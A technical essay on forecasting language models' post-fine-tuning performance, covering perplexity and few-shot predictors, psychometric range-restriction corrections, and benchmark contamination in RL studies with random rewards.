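The large number of answer pairs makes each model's test score precise, usually to within about three percentage points. That precision does little to narrow these intervals, because the correlation is calculated across only 16 models. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since eleven of the 16 are in the Qwen or Gemma families. The errors of a straight-line forecast are about 41 percent as large as those from guessing the average every time if the correlation is 0.91, and 78 percent as large if it is 0.62.

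Li and colleagues also measured a different kind of outcome from Zhang and colleagues. They used the fine-tuned versions of the 16 models that the developers had released, each with its own data, methods and budget, rather than fine-tuning the models themselves. They see this as a strength, since the test predicted results across very different training recipes. It could also have inflated the correlations. A company that can afford to train a strong base model can probably afford good fine-tuning too, so a test that detects strong base models would predict fine-tuned scores partly because of the company's budget.

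To check this, Li and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same RL training on medical questions. The models' ranking after training matched the ranking by their test scores. Qwen3-4B beat the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B, which a forecast based on size alone would have gotten wrong. But a random guess at the order of three models would be right one time in six.

Some of the test scores are also hard to explain. Qwen2.5-7B picked the good answer only 40 to 43 percent of the time, even on the easiest pairs, while always choosing A would have scored about 50 percent. Perhaps the model often replied with neither letter. In that case the test partly measures whether a base model can follow a question format, which might help predict how well it follows instructions after fine-tuning. Testing all 16 models with RuDE took only about 100 GPU hours, or roughly six GPU hours per model.

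### Perplexity and few-shot scores

Perplexity would be even easier to measure, because it needs only text, not questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research paper abstracts, all from 2025. Every model in the study predates 2025, so none could have trained on the text.

For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted performance after it well. The average Kendall coefficient between the rankings by perplexity and by performance was 0.78, so the model with lower perplexity did better in about 89 percent of pairs. For some tasks, the strength of the correlation depended on the text used to measure perplexity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the coefficient was 0.66 with Wikipedia text and 0.82 with Stack Exchange questions.

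For instruction-tuned models, the average fell to 0.51, or about 76 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Model size could also lower the figure, since the smallest base model has 70 million parameters and the smallest instruction-tuned one has about half a billion. Either way, the weaker result matters for anyone who fine-tunes a released chat model.

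Testing software can miscalculate even a simple measure like perplexity. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemma models for this reason. Gemma models need a special marker at the start of every input, but the software cut long documents into pieces without adding it. As a result, the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B needed 18.7 bits to predict each byte of Wikipedia text, while Pythia-410M, an older model about a twentieth of its size, needed 1.07.

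Results were more mixed in the study by Li and colleagues. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.93 with performance on complex instructions, slightly higher than the best result of the study's own test, RuDE, at 0.91. However, perplexity's correlation was only 0.04 on the medical benchmark and 0.09 on the legal questions. RuDE's advantage is therefore that it works moderately well in all four domains.

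In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) wanted to help developers choose between same-size versions of a model during pre-training. They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion further tokens. The variants differed in the mix of text, in how the researchers filtered or labeled it, and in the training objective. Some variants learned to predict the next token, some learned to fill in short stretches missing from a text, and others learned a mixture of the two.

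They then fine-tuned each variant on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty variants, a predictor picks the one that should do better after fine-tuning. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Zeng and colleagues tried five predictors. Two were ordinary perplexity and a version of it that measures how well the model fills in missing stretches of text. The other three were few-shot scores, meaning a model's accuracy before fine-tuning when the prompt contains worked examples (one for commonsense, five for the other tasks). The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each predictor identified the right variant.

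| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Perplexity on missing stretches | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot, with documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot, from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

Ordinary perplexity was wrong about twice as often as it was right on commonsense tasks, and it did almost as badly on the other two. Always picking the variant with the worse perplexity would have been right 62 to 67 percent of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1,225 pairs are not independent, since each variant appears in 49 of them, but even counting only 50 independent models, a useless predictor would usually score within about five points of 50 percent. Ordinary perplexity scored 12 to 17 points below 50 percent.

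The few-shot results are also surprising, because a model's few-shot score on a task was not always the best predictor of its score on that task after fine-tuning. For answering from memory, the few-shot score on the same benchmarks was right in 46.7 percent of pairs, no better than chance, while the few-shot score for answering with documents was right in 70.4 percent. The latter score was also the best predictor for its own task and nearly the best for commonsense. It may measure how well a model uses material in its prompt, which could help with many tasks, but the experiment doesn't test this.

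This predictor would help a team choose between two variants, but the team would still pick the worse one in 23 to 30 percent of cases. Combining all five scores helps a little on two of the three tasks, but still gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong. These figures come from one small model and its descendants, so the few-shot score for answering with documents may not be the best predictor for other models. Zeng and colleagues found it by comparing five candidates on the same 50 variants, which slightly overstates the best candidate's accuracy, though far less than a search through 95,284 combinations does.

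The two studies got very different results for perplexity, the only predictor they both tested. It ordered about 89 percent of pairs correctly among the base models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, but 33 to 38 percent among the variants that Zeng and colleagues trained. Both groups measured perplexity before SFT and compared it with benchmark scores afterwards, and they used some of the same benchmarks. But the largest model in Zhang's study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, while Zeng's variants were all the same size. The variants were also pre-trained on different skills, and ordinary perplexity measures only one of those skills.

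## Range restriction: why forecasts fail among similar models

The correlation between a test and an outcome depends on how widely the test scores vary in the group. Perplexity would therefore correlate more strongly with the outcome across the widely varying models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned than across the same-size variants that Zeng and colleagues compared, even if it were an equally good test in both settings.

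Psychologists know this problem from hiring and university admissions. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes how Austrian medical schools select students solely by an entrance exam. Every applicant has an exam score, but only admitted students get grades. These students all did well on the exam, so the small differences between their scores may not predict their grades well. The exam could still be useful, since it might have correctly predicted that the rejected applicants would struggle. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to conclude from such results that a test is useless, and according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, researchers still make this mistake.

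### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

Restriction is direct when the test score itself decides who stays in the group. Psychologists correct for it with a formula known as Thorndike's Case 2, given here as in R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*:

R = (r·S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²·S²/s²)

- r is the correlation between test and outcome in the selected group.
- s is the standard deviation of the test scores in that group.
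- S is the standard deviation of the test scores among all applicants.
- R is the estimated correlation among all applicants.

The same relationship also works in the other direction. If u = s/S, the fraction of the original spread that remains, then

r = R·u / √(1 − R² + R²·u²)

Suppose a test correlates at 0.9 with scores after fine-tuning across all models. In a group whose test scores are only a third as spread out, the correlation will be 0.3/√(0.19 + 0.09), or about 0.57. If test scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top 2 percent of models narrows the spread to about a third.

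The test's forecasts still miss by as many points as before. If the variance of the outcome across all models is 1, the test accounts for 0.81 of it, and the other 0.19 is scatter around the forecast line. Cutting the spread of test scores to a third cuts the variance the test accounts for to a ninth, or 0.09, but leaves the scatter at 0.19. The test now accounts for 0.09 out of 0.28, or 32 percent, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.57. Guessing the average works much better than before because the models are so alike. The forecast's errors were 44 percent as large as those from guessing the average, and now they are 82 percent as large.

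| Remaining spread of test scores | Correlation if R = 0.9 | Correlation if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A third | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 0.06 |

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that direct restriction also leaves the slope of the forecast line unchanged. Studies of fine-tuning would therefore be easier to compare if they reported the slope, the typical error in points and the spread of the test scores along with the correlation.

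The usual justification for the formula assumes that the relationship between test and outcome is a straight line and that the scatter around that line is equally wide everywhere. Data from language models can easily violate both assumptions, since scores after fine-tuning often spread out on hard benchmarks and bunch near the maximum on easy ones. Gross (1982) showed in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range* that the formula can hold even for some curved relationships with unequal scatter. But a researcher who has outcomes only for the selected group can't check whether their data follow one of those relationships.

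### Selection on something other than the test

Often something other than the test determines who is in the group. An employer might hire people by interview and later give them a reasoning test to see whether it predicts their performance. The interview narrows the range of reasoning scores only to the extent that the two are correlated. Psychologists call this indirect restriction. If Z is the interview score, X the test score and r_ZX their correlation among all applicants, the remaining spread of the test scores is

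u_X = √[1 − r_ZX²·(1 − u_Z²)]

When an employer hires the top tenth of applicants by interview score, the spread of interview scores among those hired is about 41 percent of the spread among all applicants. The spread of test scores falls to 89 percent if the interview and the test correlate at 0.5, and to 57 percent if they correlate at 0.9. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on how the employer chose people, and many studies don't record this.

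A narrow group also makes the test itself less reliable, because the real differences shrink while the noise stays the same. A formula in *Indirect Selection* links the two reliabilities to the remaining spread, and it can be rearranged to

reliability in the narrow group = 1 − (1 − reliability in the full group)/u²

A test with a reliability of 0.95 across all models would have a reliability of only 0.55 among models whose scores are a third as spread out. Someone choosing between similar models may need many more test questions than someone separating weak models from strong ones.

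### The dispute over hiring tests

Psychologists still disagree about how large these corrections should be. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of corrected figures for many hiring tests, which more than 6,500 later works have cited. They put both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews at 0.51. When Sackett and colleagues re-examined these figures, they lowered cognitive ability tests to 0.31 and structured interviews to 0.42.

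Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that newer data account for some of the changes, but much of the difference comes from the corrections. Correcting a study requires knowing the spread of scores among applicants. Usually only studies that tested applicants report it, and in many of these the employer used the test to hire, so the restriction was large. Earlier researchers averaged the restriction in these studies and applied the resulting correction to all the others. But about 80 percent of the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by other means. Their restriction was indirect and probably small, so the large correction made the tests look better than they were. Sackett and colleagues do not dispute the formulas, but they recommend making no correction when there is no sound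 basis for estimating the restriction.

Earlier critics had complained of the opposite error. Le and Schmidt (2006) cited work by Hunter and others showing that researchers had used the wrong model of range restriction and so seriously underestimated how well the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test, predicts job performance.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) raised three objections in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting*. They argued that a test can plausibly correlate as highly as 0.9 with whatever the employer used to hire. They cited studies in which employers commonly hired 30 percent of applicants or fewer. They also calculated that Sackett and colleagues had underestimated the restriction among current employees by choosing an unsuitable correction method. Oh, Mendoza and Le added that a lack of information about restriction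 doesn't mean there was none. They would estimate the applicants' spread by taking national figures and reducing them somewhat, because people who apply for the same job are more alike than workers in general.

*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) argues that employers select for ability even when they never give an ability test. They consider education and interviews, which are both related to cognitive ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities.

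Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they do favor correcting when the necessary information exists. They accepted that some settings produce strong restriction but considered these uncommon. In another reply, *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, they wrote that different selection methods generally correlate at 0.5 or lower, and that indirect restriction has a large effect only when that correlation is about 0.7 or higher.

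That reply also discusses a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues, which Oh, Mendoza and Le had cited as evidence that restriction is similar in both kinds of study. The review found average uncorrected correlations for cognitive ability of 0.34 in studies of current employees, 0.30 in studies that tested people before hiring but didn't use the test to hire, and 0.26 in studies where the employer did use it. This supports Sackett and colleagues' view that restriction is greatest when the employer uses the test itself to hire.

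The disagreement over the General Aptitude Test Battery shows how much a corrected correlation depends on the estimate of spread. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he substituted the spread of employees pooled from many jobs. He estimated that employees in a typical study had 67 percent of the applicants' spread. Sackett and colleagues, using a later reanalysis and adjusting for the similarity among applicants to the same job, estimated 86 percent. An observed correlation of 0.30 would be corrected to 0.42 under Hunter's estimate and 0.34 under theirs.

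Sackett and colleagues have the better case against applying one large correction to every study. But making no correction probably errs slightly in the other direction, and they acknowledge that it can leave a modest underestimate.

Later work has mostly supported smaller figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports 0.22 for cognitive ability in studies from this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. Corrections based on the actual applicants are now minimal in about 75 percent of cases. Kulikowski was thus right that education filters people by ability, but much of that filtering happens before they apply, and employers choose only among those who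 do. The critics still disagree, and six of them published a joint defense of ability testing in 2025, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Indirect restriction is probably stronger for models than in most studies of employees, because people often choose which models to fine-tune by their average score on a set of benchmarks. Suppose ten benchmarks correlate at 0.7 with each other. Each then correlates at about 0.85 with the average, above the 0.7 at which Sackett and colleagues expect a large effect. If someone fine-tunes only the top tenth of models by that average, those models' scores on each benchmark will have about 63 percent of the original spread.

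### Checkpoints from a single training run

Models saved at different points in one training run are about as similar as models can be. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, gives scores for 23 such checkpoints. The two groups trained a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens and averaged each checkpoint's scores on 22 benchmarks. They also briefly trained a copy of each checkpoint with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and averaged the copy's scores on 13 benchmarks from a different collection.

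The rank correlation between scores before and after SFT was 0.80 among 13 checkpoints from the earlier part of the run, but 0.44 among ten later ones. The later checkpoints also had a much narrower range of scores before SFT, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points compared with 0.95 in the earlier group.

Thorndike's formula applies to Pearson correlations, which for the same data are 0.87 among the earlier checkpoints and 0.69 among the later ones. Starting from 0.87 and cutting the spread to 39 percent, the formula gives 0.57. The correlation among the later checkpoints is therefore no lower than expected from their narrow range, but it falls from 0.69 to 0.40 without the weakest of the ten. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the earlier checkpoints made two passes through the SFT data and the later ones made only one.

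The six checkpoints with the best scores before SFT in the earlier group are even closer together:

| Training steps | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 138,000 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 195,000 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

Here the rank correlation is about −0.55. The checkpoint that scored lowest before SFT scored highest after it. Choosing the one of these six with the best score before SFT would have selected the checkpoint at 159,000 steps, which came third after SFT.

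Six points are too few to establish a negative relationship. The 95 percent interval around −0.55 runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.47. The Pearson correlation is −0.28, while the formula predicts about 0.43 for a group this narrow. If 0.43 were the true value, samples of six would give −0.28 or lower about one time in ten. The groups also ran SFT with only one random seed per checkpoint, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighboring checkpoints. All six scores after SFT lie within 1.5 points of each other.

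The scores after SFT rise almost steadily with the number of training steps, even where the scores before SFT stay flat or fall. Ranking the checkpoints by training steps alone gives a correlation of 0.96 with the scores after SFT, both among the 13 earlier checkpoints and among the ten later ones. The model was apparently still improving in ways that the 22 benchmarks didn't detect before SFT. But this ranking works only within one training run, so a developer can't use it to choose which of two different models to fine-tune.

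### When a correlation changes sign

If the formula's assumptions hold, direct restriction can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The remaining spread u is always positive, so r has the same sign as R however small u becomes. In a very narrow group, a useful test may show a correlation near zero, but it will show a negative one only by chance.

This kind of range restriction therefore can't explain why ordinary perplexity was wrong more often than right in the study by Zeng and colleagues, because it would have moved the share of correct picks toward 50 percent, not below it. A more likely cause is the variants' different training objectives. Those trained only to predict the next token had practiced exactly what ordinary perplexity measures. If practice at filling in missing text prepares a model better for fine-tuning, the variants with worse perplexity would tend to do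 better afterwards. The better results for perplexity on missing stretches fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Indirect restriction, on the other hand, can reverse a sign. Let Z again be the basis for selection, X the test and Y the outcome, and let k = 1 − u_Z². The correlation in the selected group is

r_XY = (R_XY − k·R_ZX·R_ZY) / √[(1 − k·R_ZX²)(1 − k·R_ZY²)]

Suppose a test correlates at 0.3 with scores after fine-tuning, and both correlate at 0.7 with a model's reputation among programmers. If a researcher studies only the top tenth by reputation, the variance in reputation falls by 83% (k = 0.83), and the correlation between test scores and scores after fine-tuning becomes about −0.18. This happens because a model can earn a strong reputation through good test scores or good results after fine-tuning, so among models with strong reputations, those with lower test scores tend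 to do better after fine-tuning.

A negative correlation among popular models may thus come from how people chose them. To check this, a researcher would have to fine-tune unpopular models too.

### When the sample is too wide

Studies can also make the opposite mistake and include models that nobody would seriously choose between. Here are six invented models, two at each of three sizes.

| Size | Model | Test score | Score after fine-tuning |
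|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | 10 | 24 |
| Small | B | 14 | 20 |
| Medium | C | 40 | 54 |
| Medium | D | 44 | 50 |
| Large | E | 70 | 84 |
| Large | F | 74 | 80 |

The correlation is 0.99, yet the test ranks the models within every size in the wrong order. It ranks the other 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, but picking the larger model would have worked as well for those. A developer who can afford to run only medium-sized models has to choose between C and D, and the test would lead them to choose the worse one.

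A wide range of test scores raises the correlation even for a test that has some predictive value among models of similar size. If the correlation is 0.3 among those models, and the full sample has ten times their spread of test scores, Thorndike's formula gives 0.95 for the full sample. Both figures can be correct, and the larger one is misleading only if someone uses it to choose between similar models.

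This matters for Li and colleagues' RuDE results, which also come from models of very different sizes. If a test and an outcome each correlate at 0.95 with model size, they will correlate at about 0.90 with each other even if the test measures nothing but size. A study of models that vary widely in size should therefore also report the correlation among models of similar size.

Psychologists judge the range by the group the employer will use the test on. Steel and Fariborzi objected to national figures because those figures describe workers in general, who vary more than the applicants for a particular job. Similarly, a correlation across every open model may suit a regulator who wants to sort hundreds of models by whether they need close testing, but it is the wrong one for a company that has already narrowed its choice to three.

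### Models that outsiders cannot fine-tune

Forecasts matter most for the strongest models, whose developers usually keep the weights private. Independent researchers therefore have to study weaker open models and extrapolate to stronger ones. An employer who corrects for range restriction similarly extrapolates, but from hired applicants down to rejected ones, by assuming that test scores relate to job performance in the same way for both groups.

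The standard formula for forecast error makes this look safer than it is. If a straight line fitted to n models has a typical scatter of e points, the expected error for a new model with test score x₀ is about

e·√[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²]

With 20 models, a standard deviation of 10 points on the test and a scatter of 5 points around the fitted line, the expected error is 5.1 points for a model with an average test score and only 6.2 points for a model 30 points above average. These figures hold only if the same straight line continues beyond the models studied. The line may flatten if the outcome is close to its maximum, which would make the forecast too high. It may steepen if strong models can learn from training data that weaker models can't use. The forecast would then be too low, which is the more serious error for a dangerous ability.

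The checkpoints in *No Second Run* allow a small test of this kind of extrapolation. A straight line fitted to the seven earlier checkpoints with the lowest scores before SFT can be used to forecast the six with the highest. The forecast is off by only 0.02 points at 123,000 steps, but it is 1.3 points too low at 195,000 steps and 1.7 points too low at 210,000 steps, an error larger than the range of scores among the six. These checkpoints came from a single training run, whereas a private frontier model may also differ from open models in its data, design and training methods.

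The groups behind that report were also cautious about extrapolation. Before the main run, they trained two pilot models, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and used them to find problems rather than to predict final scores. They argue that a series of small runs can forecast a large one only if scale is the only thing that changes, but in practice the data, design and training recipe often change too.

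Outsiders can still test a forecasting method before relying on it. They can fit it to weaker open models, record its forecasts for the strongest open models, and then fine-tune those models and compare the results with the forecasts. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work for even stronger private models, though passing shows only that it works up to the strongest open model.

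## Criterion contamination: when the outcome measures something else

A forecasting method can be tested by comparing its forecasts with scores after fine-tuning, but only if those scores measure the right ability. Psychologists, who call an outcome measure a criterion, met the same problem in job ratings. In 1950 Brogden and Taylor listed four ways a criterion can go wrong, and SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) gives an adapted version. A criterion may leave out something relevant (deficiency), include something irrelevant (contamination), use unequal units, or give its parts the wrong weights.

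In the classic case of contamination, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. Knowing the score may lead the supervisor to give a higher rating, regardless of the quality of the decisions. A researcher who correlates test scores with such ratings is partly correlating the test with itself.

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) cites Brogden and Taylor's point that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor. Military training grades, for example, come largely from written tests and may depend on verbal ability more than the job does. A written entrance test could then predict the grades better than it predicts the work. Contamination unrelated to the test usually makes the test look worse. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential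 Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that supervisors' liking for their subordinates was very strongly associated with the ratings they gave, independent of ability.

AI researchers use "contamination" more narrowly, to mean a model's exposure to benchmark questions during training, as Kearns (2025) does in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. This exposure contaminates the criterion if it inflates the score after fine-tuning. It can also contaminate the predictor by inflating the score on the test given beforehand.

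### Contaminated tests and contaminated outcomes

Both kinds of contamination can raise or lower a validity coefficient. The five models used to illustrate the correlation coefficient, here called A to E, score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test and 30, 20, 50, 40 and 60 after fine-tuning. Suppose two of them have memorized some of the questions, which adds 20 points to one of their scores.

| Inflated score | Models that gain 20 points | Correlation |
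|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0.80 |
| Outcome | D and E, the strongest on the test | 0.93 |
| Outcome | A and B, the weakest on the test | 0.38 |
| Test | C and E, the best after fine-tuning | 0.93 |
| Test | A and B, the worst after fine-tuning | 0.38 |

When the leak affects only the test, 0.38 accurately describes how well the flawed test predicts the real outcome, and a better test would raise it. When the leak affects the outcome, the test may be fine. It still predicts the real ability at 0.8, but the researcher sees 0.38 and may replace the test with one that is better at detecting which models memorized the questions.

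### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Experiments with RL on mathematics problems show how hard it can be to tell what a rise in a benchmark score measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

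| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the untrained model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

A reward decided by a coin flip carries no information about which answers are right. The training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that receive above-average rewards, so random rewards discourage a correct attempt as often as they encourage it. Yet random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

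Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Across the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58 percent of the improvement on average.

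One proposed explanation for why random rewards can strengthen a habit is clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a cap of 0.6. Above the cap, further upward pushes no longer count, but downward ones do. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have a cap of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so its upward pushes always count. Random pushes therefore gradually favor whatever the model was already likely to write. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

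### Were the questions in the training data?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, which was that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On problems from a May 2025 benchmark, published after both models, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered only 2 percent correctly.

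They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, by combining random numbers and operations into expressions of up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved its scores, which eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at best small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that random rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

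The truncated problems are strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's training data, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the whole gain. Besides being new, the generated problems are unlike MATH-500 in that they are long calculations with many decimal places, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on well-known problems with changed numbers, which memorized answers couldn't explain.

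Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and leaks as explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. They argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because they have less to lose. If n of G attempts are correct, accurate rewards give the correct ones a total weight of

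n(G − n)/G

and random rewards destroy this amount on average. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. But the average loss equals the entire weight, so the correct attempts end up with no advantage on average. The calculation may explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but it doesn't explain why the model improves.

As a test, Chen and colleagues trained a stronger Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a smaller, weaker Qwen model did not. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out leaks either.

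The best evidence that leaks are only part of the explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study used computer-generated problems and checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. One checkpoint started at 13.5 percent and gained an average of 13.7 points across 16 runs with random rewards. The runs varied widely, and the best reached 57 percent.

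*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the question open. Leaked test problems probably explain part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and stronger use of existing habits explains another part. Neither amounts to learning new mathematics from random rewards. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

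A forecaster could mistake a test of memory for a test of potential. In a study that included both Qwen and Llama, a model's ability to complete truncated MATH-500 problems might well predict its MATH-500 gain, but it would be of little use for predicting gains on new problems.

### Checks for leaked questions

The simplest safeguard is to measure the outcome on questions written after the model's training data was collected. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards kept a clear advantage.

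New questions are scarce, however. The AIME benchmark has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model can solve half of all such problems, chance differences in which 30 appear will typically move its score by about 9 percentage points. Running the model many times on the same 30 doesn't remove that variation. New problems may also be harder or easier than old ones, and they are no longer new to a later model that has trained on them. Programs can easily generate unlimited problems, but only of the kinds they can both write and check.

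Leaks can also enter through the fine-tuning data. Duan removed every test problem whose text matched a problem in any of six public RL training sets. Among the remaining problems, similarity to the training data was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the gain for the base model he checked. This kind of check takes little work when the fine-tuning data are public, but it can't detect leaks in pre-training data, which developers often keep private.

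Testing with truncated problems helps there because it requires only the model. But it detects only questions the model can recite, and it can raise false alarms. When Wu and colleagues showed models the first 80 percent of each 2025 AIME problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 exactly and Llama completed three, presumably because the ending of a problem is often easy to guess. The tester therefore needs new problems for comparison.

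The final version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends another control, training a copy of the model with random rewards. If the copy gains nearly as much as the model trained with correct rewards, the benchmark is a poor measure of what the correct rewards taught. This control at least doubles the amount of training, and one copy may not be enough because results with random rewards vary widely between runs. The control also can't separate memorized answers from useful habits, since random rewards may strengthen both.

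### One benchmark used twice

Using the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning can also contaminate the outcome, because both scores reflect the benchmark's peculiarities, such as its answer format, leaked questions and errors in its answer key. Suppose each score is the sum of multiple-choice skill and medical knowledge, which are unrelated and have equal variance. If fine-tuning leaves the skill unchanged but changes the knowledge so much that earlier knowledge doesn't predict later knowledge, the correlation between the scores would be 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and all of it would come from multiple-choice skill.

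Using the same benchmark for the test and the outcome doesn't always make the test look more predictive. When Zeng and colleagues compared variants of a small model on questions answered from memory, earlier scores on the same benchmarks predicted the results no better than chance. But a high correlation between two scores on one benchmark is hard to interpret without another measure of the outcome.

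Using half the questions for the predictor and the other half for the outcome takes almost no extra work. It stops luck in the choice of questions from affecting both scores in the same way, but the halves still share a format and may both have leaked. Using two different benchmarks, as in the study of checkpoints by SII and Xinxu AI, removes more of the overlap. It also takes more work, and the correlation may fall simply because the benchmarks measure different skills. Zhang and colleagues found that the benchmarks they studied often ranked models differently even without any fine-tuning between the measurements.

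If luck makes a model's starting score on a problem too high, every fine-tuned version of that model will seem to have gained too little on it, and the versions will appear to agree more than they do. To avoid this, Duan used separate samples of the starting model's answers for the two sides of each comparison. The estimated noise ceiling fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for one base model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other. For one of these models, the separate samples required 64 more attempts at each problem.

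### Learning the answer format

Part of a base model's gain can come from better formatting. Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separates the user's question from the reply. Wu and colleagues found that adding Qwen's official template sharply lowered the scores of its base models, which had never been trained with it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without the template.

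Changing the prompt can affect a model's score as much as training does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt unrelated to mathematics that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Shao and colleagues found that making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, but doing the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct cut its score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

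A format control prompts the original model to use the expected answer format before testers measure the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Trying several prompts takes far less compute than training, but a tester can miss the best one, so the remaining gain may still include some format learning.

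Another control, which takes more compute, is to train a copy of the model with rewards for format alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 points this way and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, which leaves 15.3 points for everything besides format. But subtracting the full 13.8 points may remove too much. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the right format only in answers without Python, the gain disappeared. The format reward had apparently helped by encouraging the model to reason in code, which changes its method as well as its presentation.

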